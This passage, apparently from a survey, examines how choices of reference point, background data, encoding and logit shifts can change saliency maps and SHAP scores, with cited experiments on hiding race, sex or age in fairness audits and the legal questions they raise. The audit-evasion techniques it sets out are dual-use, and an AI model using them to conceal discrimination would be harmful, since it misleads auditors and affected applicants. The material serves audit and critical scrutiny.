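The two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat. IG would then compare a peak in one with a flat stretch in the other, and the scores would partly reflect the starting times. To prevent this, the researchers slide the resting recording through one heartbeat, multiply the two signals sample by sample at each position, add the products, and use the position with the largest total. If the active recording starts a little later, the best-matching reference shifts by the same amount.

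Getnet and colleagues illustrate the effect of misalignment with two segments from a runner, but they do not measure how much alignment improves the maps. Sliding also cannot line up every beat, because a runner's heart beats faster during a run than at rest.

The P and T waves, two small waves of the heartbeat, scored highest, and the tall spike between them (the QRS complex) scored low. The researchers attribute this to exercise changing the spike least. The alignment may also contribute, because the total tends to be largest when the tall spikes coincide. The recording then differs little from its reference at the spikes, and IG assigns low scores to features close to their reference values.

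### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier's output offers another way to change a map, this time with the same input and the same reference. In a classifier that ends in a softmax, the raw score $z_c$ for class $c$ is a logit, and the probability of the class is

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If someone adds the same number to every logit, the numerator and denominator both grow by the same factor, and the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can depend on the input. Adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but the slopes of each logit change:

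$$\frac{\partial (z_c + g)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_2$. The probabilities depend only on the difference, $2x_1$, so the second feature is irrelevant to the decision. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 1), which already attributes some importance to the second feature. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient to (2, 6), which makes the irrelevant feature appear to matter more than the relevant one.

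Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They used Grad-CAM, which weights each activation map of a late layer by the average slope of the output with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. This required no training or changes to the images.

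In all three illustrations, the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits (for a football, a maze and a dog) moved to the top-left corner, while those computed from probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not remove the term added to the logits, because it has no effect on the loss.

*How to Probe* (2025) reports a related problem with LRP, whose maps for the class "bighorn" differ between two equivalent classifiers built on the same frozen network. The paper also tests classifiers trained with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same number to every logit would change these classifiers' probabilities, so the training loss constrains the term common to all logits.

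The gradients of logits usually highlight recognisable objects, even though ordinary training with a softmax leaves $g$ free, so they could look like noise. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also measures how typical an image is of its class. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100 so that this measure matched the real images better, its gradients became more structured and informative, though its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the match worse had the opposite effect on the gradients. A map of the "fox" logit may therefore show what makes the image a typical fox picture rather than why the model chose "fox" over "dog". For the same reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests record changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits.

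### Why probabilities escape

Adding $g$ to every logit does not change the probabilities as functions of the input, so their gradients cannot change either. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show how the added term cancels. The slope of a probability depends on how far the slope of its own logit exceeds the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities:

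$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k y_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

Adding $g$ changes the gradient of every logit by the same amount. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the probability-weighted average of these gradients also changes by that amount, so the difference between each logit's gradient and the average stays the same. In the two-class example, the gradient of $y_1$ is proportional to (2, 0) before and after the change.

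The drawback is that these gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, rewrites the Grad-CAM map of a probability, $E_c^{\mathrm{post}}$, as a weighted sum of differences between the maps of the logits, before Grad-CAM removes negative values:

$$E_c^{\mathrm{post}} = y_c \sum_{k \neq c} y_k\,\big(E_c^{\mathrm{pre}} - E_k^{\mathrm{pre}}\big)$$

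A term common to all the logits cancels out of each difference. But when $y_c$ is close to 1, every other $y_k$ is close to 0, and the whole map fades. One network identified an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and Grad-CAM then failed to highlight the animal. IG is less affected because it also includes slopes from parts of the path where the model is less certain.

Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. This kept the axolotl visible and, in another photograph, kept the map for "tiger cat" from highlighting a nearby dog. However, including the logit also restores its weakness, because the slope of $g$ no longer cancels. Cai's experiments used ordinary pretrained networks with no $g$ added.

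If a method uses gradients at only one input, replacing the probability with its logarithm, with no other change, leaves the map's pattern the same. The logarithm's gradient is just the probability's gradient divided by $y_c$. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) computes its maps from negative log-probabilities, and notes that gradients of logits are still more common.

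Other recent work explains the difference between two logits, $z_a - z_b$. The function $g$ cancels in this difference, and the slopes do not shrink merely because the model is certain. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies IG to this difference, using learned concepts instead of pixels as features. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves that any pattern can be added to the maps of HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, without changing a prediction. It proposes maps that explain why the model favours one class over another. The analyst must then choose the second class, and that choice can change the map.

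### Methods against transformations

In the table below, "holds" means that the map stays the same or, for reordering and rotation, moves with the input. "Changes" means that the map can differ even though every prediction stays the same. A moving reference goes through the same transformation as the input. For input transformations in networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, the gradient times input column also covers the LRP variant that assigns some relevance to the bias.

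| Transformation | Raw gradient | Gradient times input | IG, zero reference | IG, moving reference | Shapley values, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Holds | Changes | Changes | Holds | Holds |
| Change of units | Changes | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Logarithm of a feature | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Holds |
| Reordering that the model ignores | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
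| Rotation of coordinates that the model ignores | Holds | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Function added to every logit, map explains one logit | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Function added to every logit, map explains a probability or a difference between logits | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

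## Can these choices hide a sensitive attribute in an audit?

An auditor of a lending or hiring model often wants to know whether it uses a sensitive attribute, meaning a feature such as race, sex or age that should not influence the decision. One way to check is SHAP, which gives every column of a table a score for its part in a prediction. The score depends on the background data and on how the table represents each feature, and the company under audit may control both. Experiments show that either choice can shrink the score of a sensitive attribute while the model still uses it, so a low score for race does not establish that race hardly mattered.

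### Choosing the background rows

SHAP explains the gap between one prediction and the average prediction over the background data. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that each score is itself an average. One can compute Shapley values with each background row as the only reference point, then average the results:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\, A_i(x, z_j)$$

Here $A_i(x, z_j)$ is the score of feature $i$ when row $z_j$ is the reference point, and $w_j$ is the weight of that row. The weights sum to 1 and are normally equal. Whoever chooses the rows also chooses the weights, because leaving out a row sets its weight to zero, and adding similar rows increases the weight of that kind of row.

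The following example uses invented numbers. A lender's model awards points according to sex and savings. Anyone with large savings gets 100 points. Among people with small savings, men get 60 points and women get 20. A woman with small savings applies and gets 20. Her scores against three possible background rows are:

| Background row | Score for sex | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Man with small savings | −40 | 0 |
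| Man with large savings | −20 | −60 |
| Woman with large savings | 0 | −80 |
| Average of the three | −20 | −46.7 |

In the second row, switching sex first doesn't change the score, because everyone with large savings gets 100 points. Switching sex after savings lowers the score by 40 points, and the Shapley formula averages the changes from the two orders.

Sex gets a score of −20 with all three rows as background data, −40 with only the first row, and 0 with only the third. The model is the same each time, and it always gives a woman with small savings 40 points less than a man with small savings. Even with only men in the background, the score depends on which rows are used, since the two men in the table give scores of −40 and −20.

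Merrick and Taly give a simpler case, in which a moving company's model recommends every male applicant and no female applicants. In their example population, 90% of applicants are men. With this population as the background, a man's sex gets a score of only 0.10, because SHAP explains only the difference between his recommendation of 1 and the average of 0.9. With a background in which all combinations of features are equally likely, the score is 0.50. By the same arithmetic, an all-male background would give a score of zero.

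An average score can also hide large effects when positive and negative scores cancel out. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210. But when they compared the prediction with individual background rows, the hour had the largest score of any feature for more than 60% of the rows, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A sensitive attribute could have a small average score for the same reason.

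### No neutral background to insist on

An auditor can't simply forbid the company to make these choices, because some of them make the explanation better. Merrick and Taly examined a loan applicant with a high income whom a model had rejected. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. When they compared the applicant with only the accepted applicants, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is more useful for learning what separated this application from the successful ones.

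*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which a feature appears to protect an applicant against rejection only when the applicant is compared with the training data as a whole.

As with images, a background of zeros is not neutral for tabular data. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds four numbers. An input value of 3 gets a score of 3 against a background of zeros, but about −2 against 100 rows with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 10.

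### How much honest sampling changes the scores

Using a whole dataset as the background can be slow, so analysts usually draw a sample. The SHAP software library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows for its tree-model explainer when the analyst supplies the background. If the analyst supplies none, the explainer can use the number of training examples that went down each branch of the trees.

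Explanations based on a random sample of 100 background rows can vary a lot between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same models five times, with a new sample of 100 rows each time. For a neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Some of the variation may come from the software's sampling of feature combinations rather than from the new background rows.

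In one case, two SHAP runs on the same confident credit refusal produced top-three lists that shared no features. An auditor who repeats a company's calculation and gets a different ranking therefore can't conclude that the company cheated. A company could also run SHAP several times and show only the result it liked best.

Summarising the background by a few cluster centres can make SHAP scores more consistent between runs. It also changes what SHAP compares the prediction with, so consistent scores do not show that the background is suitable. On the credit records, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that the top three features in 78% to 90% of the explanations based on cluster centres differed from those in the full-background explanation by more than the study's reference level.

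### Cherry-picked rows in an audit

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, tested what a company could achieve by choosing the rows deliberately. In their imagined audit, outcomes differ between two groups, such as men and women. The company replies that the model doesn't use sex, and that the difference comes from acceptable features that vary with sex.

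Such a reply can be true. In the researchers' simulated data for a job that involves heavy lifting, employers hired 73.3% of men and 11.0% of women, although the decisions depended only on height and muscle mass. The auditor therefore needs to know how much of the difference comes from the model's direct use of the sensitive attribute.

To find out, the auditor explains the predictions for one group with the other group as the background, then averages the scores over the people in the first group. By completeness, these average scores add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs:

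$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \text{average output in group 0} - \text{average output in group 1}$$

If the sensitive attribute has a large share of this sum, the auditor rejects the model. Citing privacy, the company provides only a sample of people from each group. The auditor's view is as follows:

| The auditor can see | The auditor cannot see |
|---|---|
| The model's output for every person in both groups | The other features of people outside the samples |
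| The full records of the people in the samples | How the company chose the samples |
| The model's output for any input the auditor submits | The inner workings of the model |

The auditor also runs two statistical tests that compare the outputs for the sampled people with those for everyone in their group. On honest random samples, the tests raised false alarms 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, within the intended 5% limit.

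Laberge and colleagues ran 46 trials on four public datasets, with 200 people in each sample. They used random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, and on two of the datasets also neural networks. The company sampled the explained group honestly and cherry-picked only the background group. The table gives the median reduction in the size of the sensitive attribute's score:

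| Dataset | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 6,150 offenders in Florida | A new offence within two years | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing: 41,175 bank customers | Subscription to a term deposit | Age from 30 to 60, or outside it | About 90% |
| Adult Income: 48,842 people in a US census | Income above 50,000 dollars | Sex | About 50% |
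| Communities: 1,994 US communities | Violent crime below the median rate | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | About 50% |

The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. Repeatedly drawing random samples and keeping the most favourable one reduced the scores less than the manipulation did in the same computing time. In one example from Adult Income, sex went from having the most negative score of any feature to sixth place.

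Neither the model nor the difference in outcomes had changed. Since the scores must still add up to the difference between the two samples, a smaller share for the sensitive attribute leaves a larger share for the other features. The disparity would seem to the auditor to come mostly from features such as education or working hours, which supports the company's claim.

An auditor cannot detect this manipulation by repeating the calculation. The cherry-picked rows are real records, and running the standard software on them gives the scores that the company reported. Those scores are correct for the chosen rows, but the company falsely claims that the rows are a random sample of the group.

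These results apply to audits in which the company chooses the rows and the auditor sees few complete records. Even after a reduction of about 50%, a score may be large enough to attract attention. Laberge and colleagues mainly targeted one attribute at a time, but a real dataset may contain several columns that reveal the same information. In Adult Income, for example, marital status and family relationship both give information about sex. In preliminary trials that targeted all three columns, the scores of two fell considerably, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. The method also works only on the common form of SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones.

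### Replacing ages with ranges

A company can also change the columns instead of the choice of rows. Analysts often replace exact ages with ranges, or bins, for reasons unrelated to explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects SHAP in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. In their audit scenario, the auditor can query the model but receives data that the company has already prepared, and cannot change how it was prepared.

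The researchers' main example uses ACS Income, a dataset of 46,144 people in Virginia, and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, exact age scored 0.99 and was the most important feature. The researchers then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. The person's age score fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. The paper is inconsistent about the original score, which another passage gives as −0.59.

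The effect follows from how SHAP compares values. Binning can bring a person's age closer to the ages in the background data, and a feature that is close to its reference value usually gets little credit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender's model gives 0.02 points per year of age plus 0.1 for a degree, and approves anyone with at least 1 point. A 30-year-old with a degree gets 0.7 points, so the lender refuses the loan. The people in the background data are 35, 45 and 60, which makes their average age 46.7. The applicant's age score is

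$$0.02 \times (30 - 46.7) \approx -0.33$$

Now let the analyst record everyone under 50 as 40 and everyone else as 60. The background ages become 40, 40 and 60, which still average 46.7. The applicant also becomes 40, so the age score shrinks:

$$0.02 \times (40 - 46.7) \approx -0.13$$

The lender's formula is the same in both calculations and the decision is still a refusal, but the model's total for the applicant has risen from 0.7 to 0.9.

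### Retrained models and fixed models

Hwang and colleagues retrain the model after binning in some experiments and keep it fixed in others. Only the fixed-model experiments can show that the same model gets a different explanation.

In the retraining experiments, the researchers binned the ages, trained a new model on the binned data and explained that model. For some people, age moved by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking. The dataset has only eight features, but the researchers one-hot encoded the categories, giving each its own yes-or-no column, so the ranking has more than 20 places. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. With more bins, the average importance of age rose again.

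A model trained on coarse ages may really depend less on age, and the new scores may correctly reflect this, so these changes don't show that SHAP was inaccurate.

In the fixed-model experiments, the researchers trained the model on exact ages and then changed only the inputs that SHAP received. They also used a search program to find the bins that made age look least important. On ACS Income and a public health insurance dataset, age ranked lower with these bins than with exact ages, and usually lower than with bins of equal width. The advantage shrank as the number of bins grew, because the search became harder.

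The paper gives contradictory accounts of whether the model stays fixed in this design. It stays fixed in the description of the experiments, but in a later passage on the attack it always learns from the transformed feature. A fixed model is the more likely reading, because the introduction and the caption to the example with 12 bins both describe one.

### Fidelity

The researchers required their chosen bins to preserve a minimum level of fidelity, which is the share of explanations whose scores still add up to the originally predicted class. The results for age were as follows:

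| Number of bins | Fidelity, ACS Income | Fidelity, public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| 7 | 94.6% | 97.4% |

With two bins on ACS Income, the scores indicated the wrong class for 11.4% of people. Binning therefore preserves the model's behaviour only approximately, whereas a constant shift that the biases cancel preserves every output exactly.

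Fidelity is also a fairly low standard, since it depends only on the class. The invented applicant above would count as a success, because the lender refuses the loan at both 0.7 and 0.9 points. An explanation can have perfect fidelity by this definition and still add up to a different number from the one the lender used to decide the case.

### A second test of binned ages

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, clarifies what SHAP explains when the model is fixed. Let $q$ be the step that bins the ages and $B$ the background data. Then

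$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \mathrm{SHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

On the left, the analyst puts the binning step in front of the model and explains the prediction for the original person. On the right, the analyst leaves the model unchanged and bins the ages of both the person and the background rows before explaining the prediction. The two are equal because SHAP builds its test inputs by taking each feature from either the person or a background row, and binning the age before or after this mixing gives the same input.

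Patel then measured the effect on the Adult Income dataset by explaining a fixed random forest's predictions for 120 people. Patel grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins of equal width, every age under about 41 was replaced with 29.

To separate the effect of binning from chance, Patel also reran SHAP repeatedly without changing anything. The median change in the age score from binning was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the median change from rerunning. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. But depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept the same class while their age score changed more than it did in 95% of the reruns.

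The rankings changed much less than the scores. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations never fell below 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. With the coarsest equal-width bins, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people, but this seldom changed the overall order much.

This seems to conflict with falls from first to fifth place and shifts of 20 places, partly because Patel reports typical results, while Hwang and colleagues highlight the largest changes, some of which involve retrained models. Patel also kept each categorical feature in one column, so a feature has fewer places to move through. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary binning often changes how important age looks without changing which features come first. Someone who wants to hide age in a particular case can look for bins, or a person, where the effect is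 larger.

Patel ran the same test on LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for many inputs similar to the person's. LIME's age score changed by more than it varied between reruns for only two of the six sets of bins. But LIME's scores also varied more from run to run, which can conceal a real effect, so this result doesn't mean LIME is safer.

### Merging categories of race

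Merging categories is the equivalent of binning numbers. Hwang and colleagues started with four categories of race (White, Black, Asian and Other) and merged them in several ways.

Retraining the model with race coded as one category against all the rest lowered the average score for race in every case. With White against the rest, the fall was small, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. In the attack experiments, combining White with Black and Asian with Other brought the importance of race close to zero on the health insurance data. Fidelity in the race experiments was between 98.0% and 99.7%, higher than for any of the age bins.

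The researchers suspect that being White was a strong signal for the model, and that merging White people with another group diluted it. These scores also call for caution because race occupied several yes-or-no columns, and the researchers added up the columns' scores to get a total for race. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls this common practice "generally not justified and false". *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) explains that the score of a group of columns generally differs from the sum of their separate scores.

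The score for race can depend on whether race is encoded as one feature or two. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if income is high, the column "White" is 1 and the column "Black" is 0. When a White applicant with a high income is compared with a Black applicant with a low income, all three columns must change before the output goes from 0 to 1. Each column gets a score of one third, so race gets two thirds in total. If race is a single feature, only two features must change, and race gets one half.

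The total for race therefore depends partly on how many columns represent it. Merging categories can reduce the number of columns, so some of the change in the score may come from adding up fewer columns rather than from the model's behavior. The experiments don't show how much.

### Is the lower score simply correct?

A company could defend its lower scores by pointing out that a coarse feature carries less information. If a column records only whether someone is under 50, a model cannot use it to treat a 30-year-old differently from a 45-year-old, so we would expect the column to get lower SHAP scores than an exact age.

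This defence is sound if the model that makes the decisions also receives the binned ages, because the company has then changed the model's behaviour and the lower score reflects that change. The same applies to a model that receives a merged category for White and Black applicants, although it may still distinguish between them through other columns that vary with race.

The defence fails if the deployed model receives exact ages and only the explanation uses bins. By Patel's equation, the score then describes how the model would treat a person of a different age, compared with people whose ages have also changed. In the invented example, −0.13 is the correct age score for a 40-year-old, but the lender refused a 30-year-old, whose score was −0.33.

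Patel leaves open whether SHAP's sensitivity to binning is a strength or a defect, because the answer depends on what the reader thinks the explanation is about. An auditor usually wants to know why the model made a decision about a real person, so the relevant encoding is the one the model used at the time. But an auditor who can reach the model only through the binning step cannot discover that the deployed version uses exact ages, because every age under 50 returns the same output.

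## Who could misuse this, and what depends on the explanation?

In the audit experiments, one company trained the model, prepared the data and supplied the background rows. In practice, different organizations often do these jobs. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model from one firm, run another firm's explanation software on it, and feed it scans from an outside clinic. Each of them could change a saliency map, on purpose or by mistake, but only through the steps it controls.

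### Who controls what

| Person | What they control | How they could change the map | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, data preparation, encoding | Shift the data and correct the biases, merge categories, or retrain the model | A strange pattern or unexplained grouping in the numbers that reach the model, or weights that differ from an earlier copy |
| Person who runs the explanation | Reference point, background data, output explained, method and settings | Pick whichever choice gives the preferred map, or rerun a method that involves chance | A different map with another reasonable reference or a fresh random sample |
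| Supplier of the input | The image or record | Add a change too small to see | A different map from the original file or a new scan |
| Auditor or affected person | Which cases to examine and, with enough access, their own reference point | Show only the comparison that makes the company look worst | A different result when the company tries other comparisons |

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, focuses on the person who runs the explanation, who may not be allowed to change the model or its data. This person can still switch methods, change the settings, or rerun a method until it gives a convenient result. Each of these explanations is technically correct, so the deception lies only in choosing which one to present.

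In the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a bank might want to hide discrimination, a car manufacturer might want to blame an accident on the driver, and an insurer might favour explanations that point towards cheaper treatment. The paper names no organisation that has done any of this. The experiments with the cat, the cherry-picked rows and the age bins show that manipulation is possible, but they do not document anyone deceiving a real patient or loan applicant. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because a person who selects one correct explanation from many leaves little evidence.

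### Misreading without any intent to deceive

An honest analyst can make the same choices and draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a radiologist might use Integrated Gradients (IG) to check a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where the escaped air looks almost black. If the software uses a black reference image by default, IG assigns almost no importance to the dark area, as in the killer whale example. The radiologist may conclude that the model relies on the wrong part of the image and reject a sound model.

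The same default can also hide a fault in the model. If the model has learned to recognise one hospital's scans by their black borders, the map gives those borders no credit and looks reassuring. In both cases the calculation is correct and nobody meant to mislead, but the patient is as badly off as if the deception were deliberate.

Analysts can also mistake an attribution for a cause. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical model whose data include age and blood pressure but not smoking. An explanation could point to age even if smoking caused the disease. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same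 prediction was below 0.5. Two careful analysts using different software could therefore report different reasons for the same decision.

Finding unknown faults is even harder. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the problem to someone who did not know what to look for. As the title indicates, an analyst can't count on explanations for this, even when nobody has tampered with them.

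### Changing one input or retraining the model

Two other well-known methods change a map while keeping the prediction. One is to alter a single input. In 2019, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. showed that changes too small for people to notice can greatly alter an image's map while the network predicts the same class. This is possible because two nearly identical images can have similar outputs but very different slopes.

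These early attacks needed access to the network's weights. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. It changed maps from raw gradients, IG and a version of SHAP for neural networks. Someone who supplies images and can see the resulting maps could therefore attempt it without the developer's help.

The other way is to retrain the model. Heo and colleagues did this in 2019 with image classifiers, whose maps became misleading while their predictions stayed accurate. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, distinguish two results. The maps for one class may come to resemble those for another, or the maps may become meaningless for every input. Their own method pushes the maps towards the edges of the image. Training with it took about five hours per network on a single graphics card, so a developer would not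 need unusual resources.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a biased classifier for tabular data can look harmless in the explanations both methods produce. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial combinations of features, many of them unlike any real person. A developer can make the model give unbiased predictions on such combinations and still discriminate against real applicants. An auditor could expose this discrimination by comparing the model's decisions about real people.

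Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, extended the input attack to vision-language models, which process images and text together. They tested three versions of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with descriptions. Its heatmaps show how closely each patch of an image matches a given text. In one example, the model still recognised a bench after the attack, but the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant part of the scene.

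Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack, where 1 means the same patches and 0 means none in common:

| Image collection | Overlap across the three versions of CLIP | Largest change in a predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.004 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.000 |

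The attack barely changed the predictions in any of the three collections, but its effect on the heatmaps varied. On Flickr30k, most of the highlighted patches stayed the same, so the attack did not redirect every map as completely as the bench example suggests. The attack also requires gradient information from the model, which is easy to get for a public model such as CLIP but not for one that a company keeps private.

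### Why reference and encoding choices are harder to challenge

An investigator can detect an altered image or a retrained model by comparing it with the original, if both copies are available. Changing the reference point leaves no such trace, because it alters neither the image nor the model.

Black reference images, random background samples and age ranges are common choices. An auditor who objects to one of them has to show why it was unsuitable for this question. Proving that someone chose it in order to deceive is harder.

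Some encodings, such as the cat-shaped shift, would not be mistaken for routine practice. Choosing a reference point also gives less freedom than retraining, since no reference point can make IG assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. The most plausible misuse is therefore a modest one, in which someone selects an ordinary setting that makes an important feature look less important.

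### What depends on the explanation

A doctor may use a heatmap to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Babadi and Karimipour describe a model that correctly detects pneumonia while a manipulated map highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray. The doctor may then doubt a correct result and delay treatment. A convincing map can also make a wrong prediction look sound. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) supports such explanations, but reports a finding that they did not reduce, and sometimes increased, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically.

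In lending, a rejected applicant may want to use an explanation to contest the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations give the applicant only weak grounds. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, but it does not establish that the refusal itself was wrong. They identify three stronger kinds of evidence:

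- equally well-supported models that reach different decisions about the applicant
- incorrect information in the applicant's record
- relevant facts that the model did not consider and that would reverse the decision

If a manipulated explanation makes sex or age appear unimportant, the applicant may never ask for the stronger evidence usually needed to win a discrimination case. The manipulation can therefore do damage even though an honest explanation would seldom win the case by itself.

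Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations that make automated decisions with significant effects on people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 lets the affected person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues explain that, under the official guidance, organisations should give a simple account of the reasons or criteria but do not necessarily have to disclose the algorithm. The law also does not specify a technical method, so an organisation that uses SHAP for this purpose can choose the background data too.

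Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, the deployer (the organisation that used the system to make the decision) must provide a clear and meaningful explanation, rather than the company that built the system. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A bank may therefore be responsible for an explanation whose encoding and default reference point came from its supplier.

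As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether people can already rely on Article 86. The EU amended the Act this year with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for a group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general application date is still 2 August 2026. On that basis, the right already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems, so a company could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply.

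### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations computed after a decision cannot serve these legal purposes when the two sides have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to provide the one that is hardest to contest. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data, and even the model, since several models may be equally accurate. The applicant cannot prove that the bank chose the wrong explanation because, according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision.

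Two examples illustrate how much freedom a provider, such as a bank, has in choosing an explanation. In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the SHAP reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all of the credit from one feature to the other. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels. These are individual cases compared by eye, so they show that a provider has a choice but don't measure how often it matters.

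They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Their criticism does not apply to cooperative situations such as debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis, where the people who choose the explanation also want it to be useful.

One objection is that the interests of a bank and its customers are not always so opposed. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, a participant suggested that a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve conflicts of interest. But the study also includes the remark that the provider would not want to reveal more than necessary, which is the behaviour Bordt and colleagues expect.

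Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, offer a more practical reply. They accept that contesting a decision is adversarial, but want to preserve people's ability to do it. They study counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have received the loan if your income were 5,000 dollars higher". A bank that provides only one explanation can choose an unhelpful one. Huang and Grote would let applicants ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the statistics. A woman could then ask whether the bank would have approved the same application from a man.

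This proposal has drawbacks. Someone would have to pay the case workers, and the bank would have to limit questions because unlimited ones could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information. Some errors also have simpler remedies. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, showing the applicant her record is more reliable than relying on an explanation to expose the mistake.

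Much of the original criticism still holds under this reply, because the reply relies on letting the recipient test the model directly. The bank no longer chooses the comparison, but it could still hide its use of exact ages behind a binning step.

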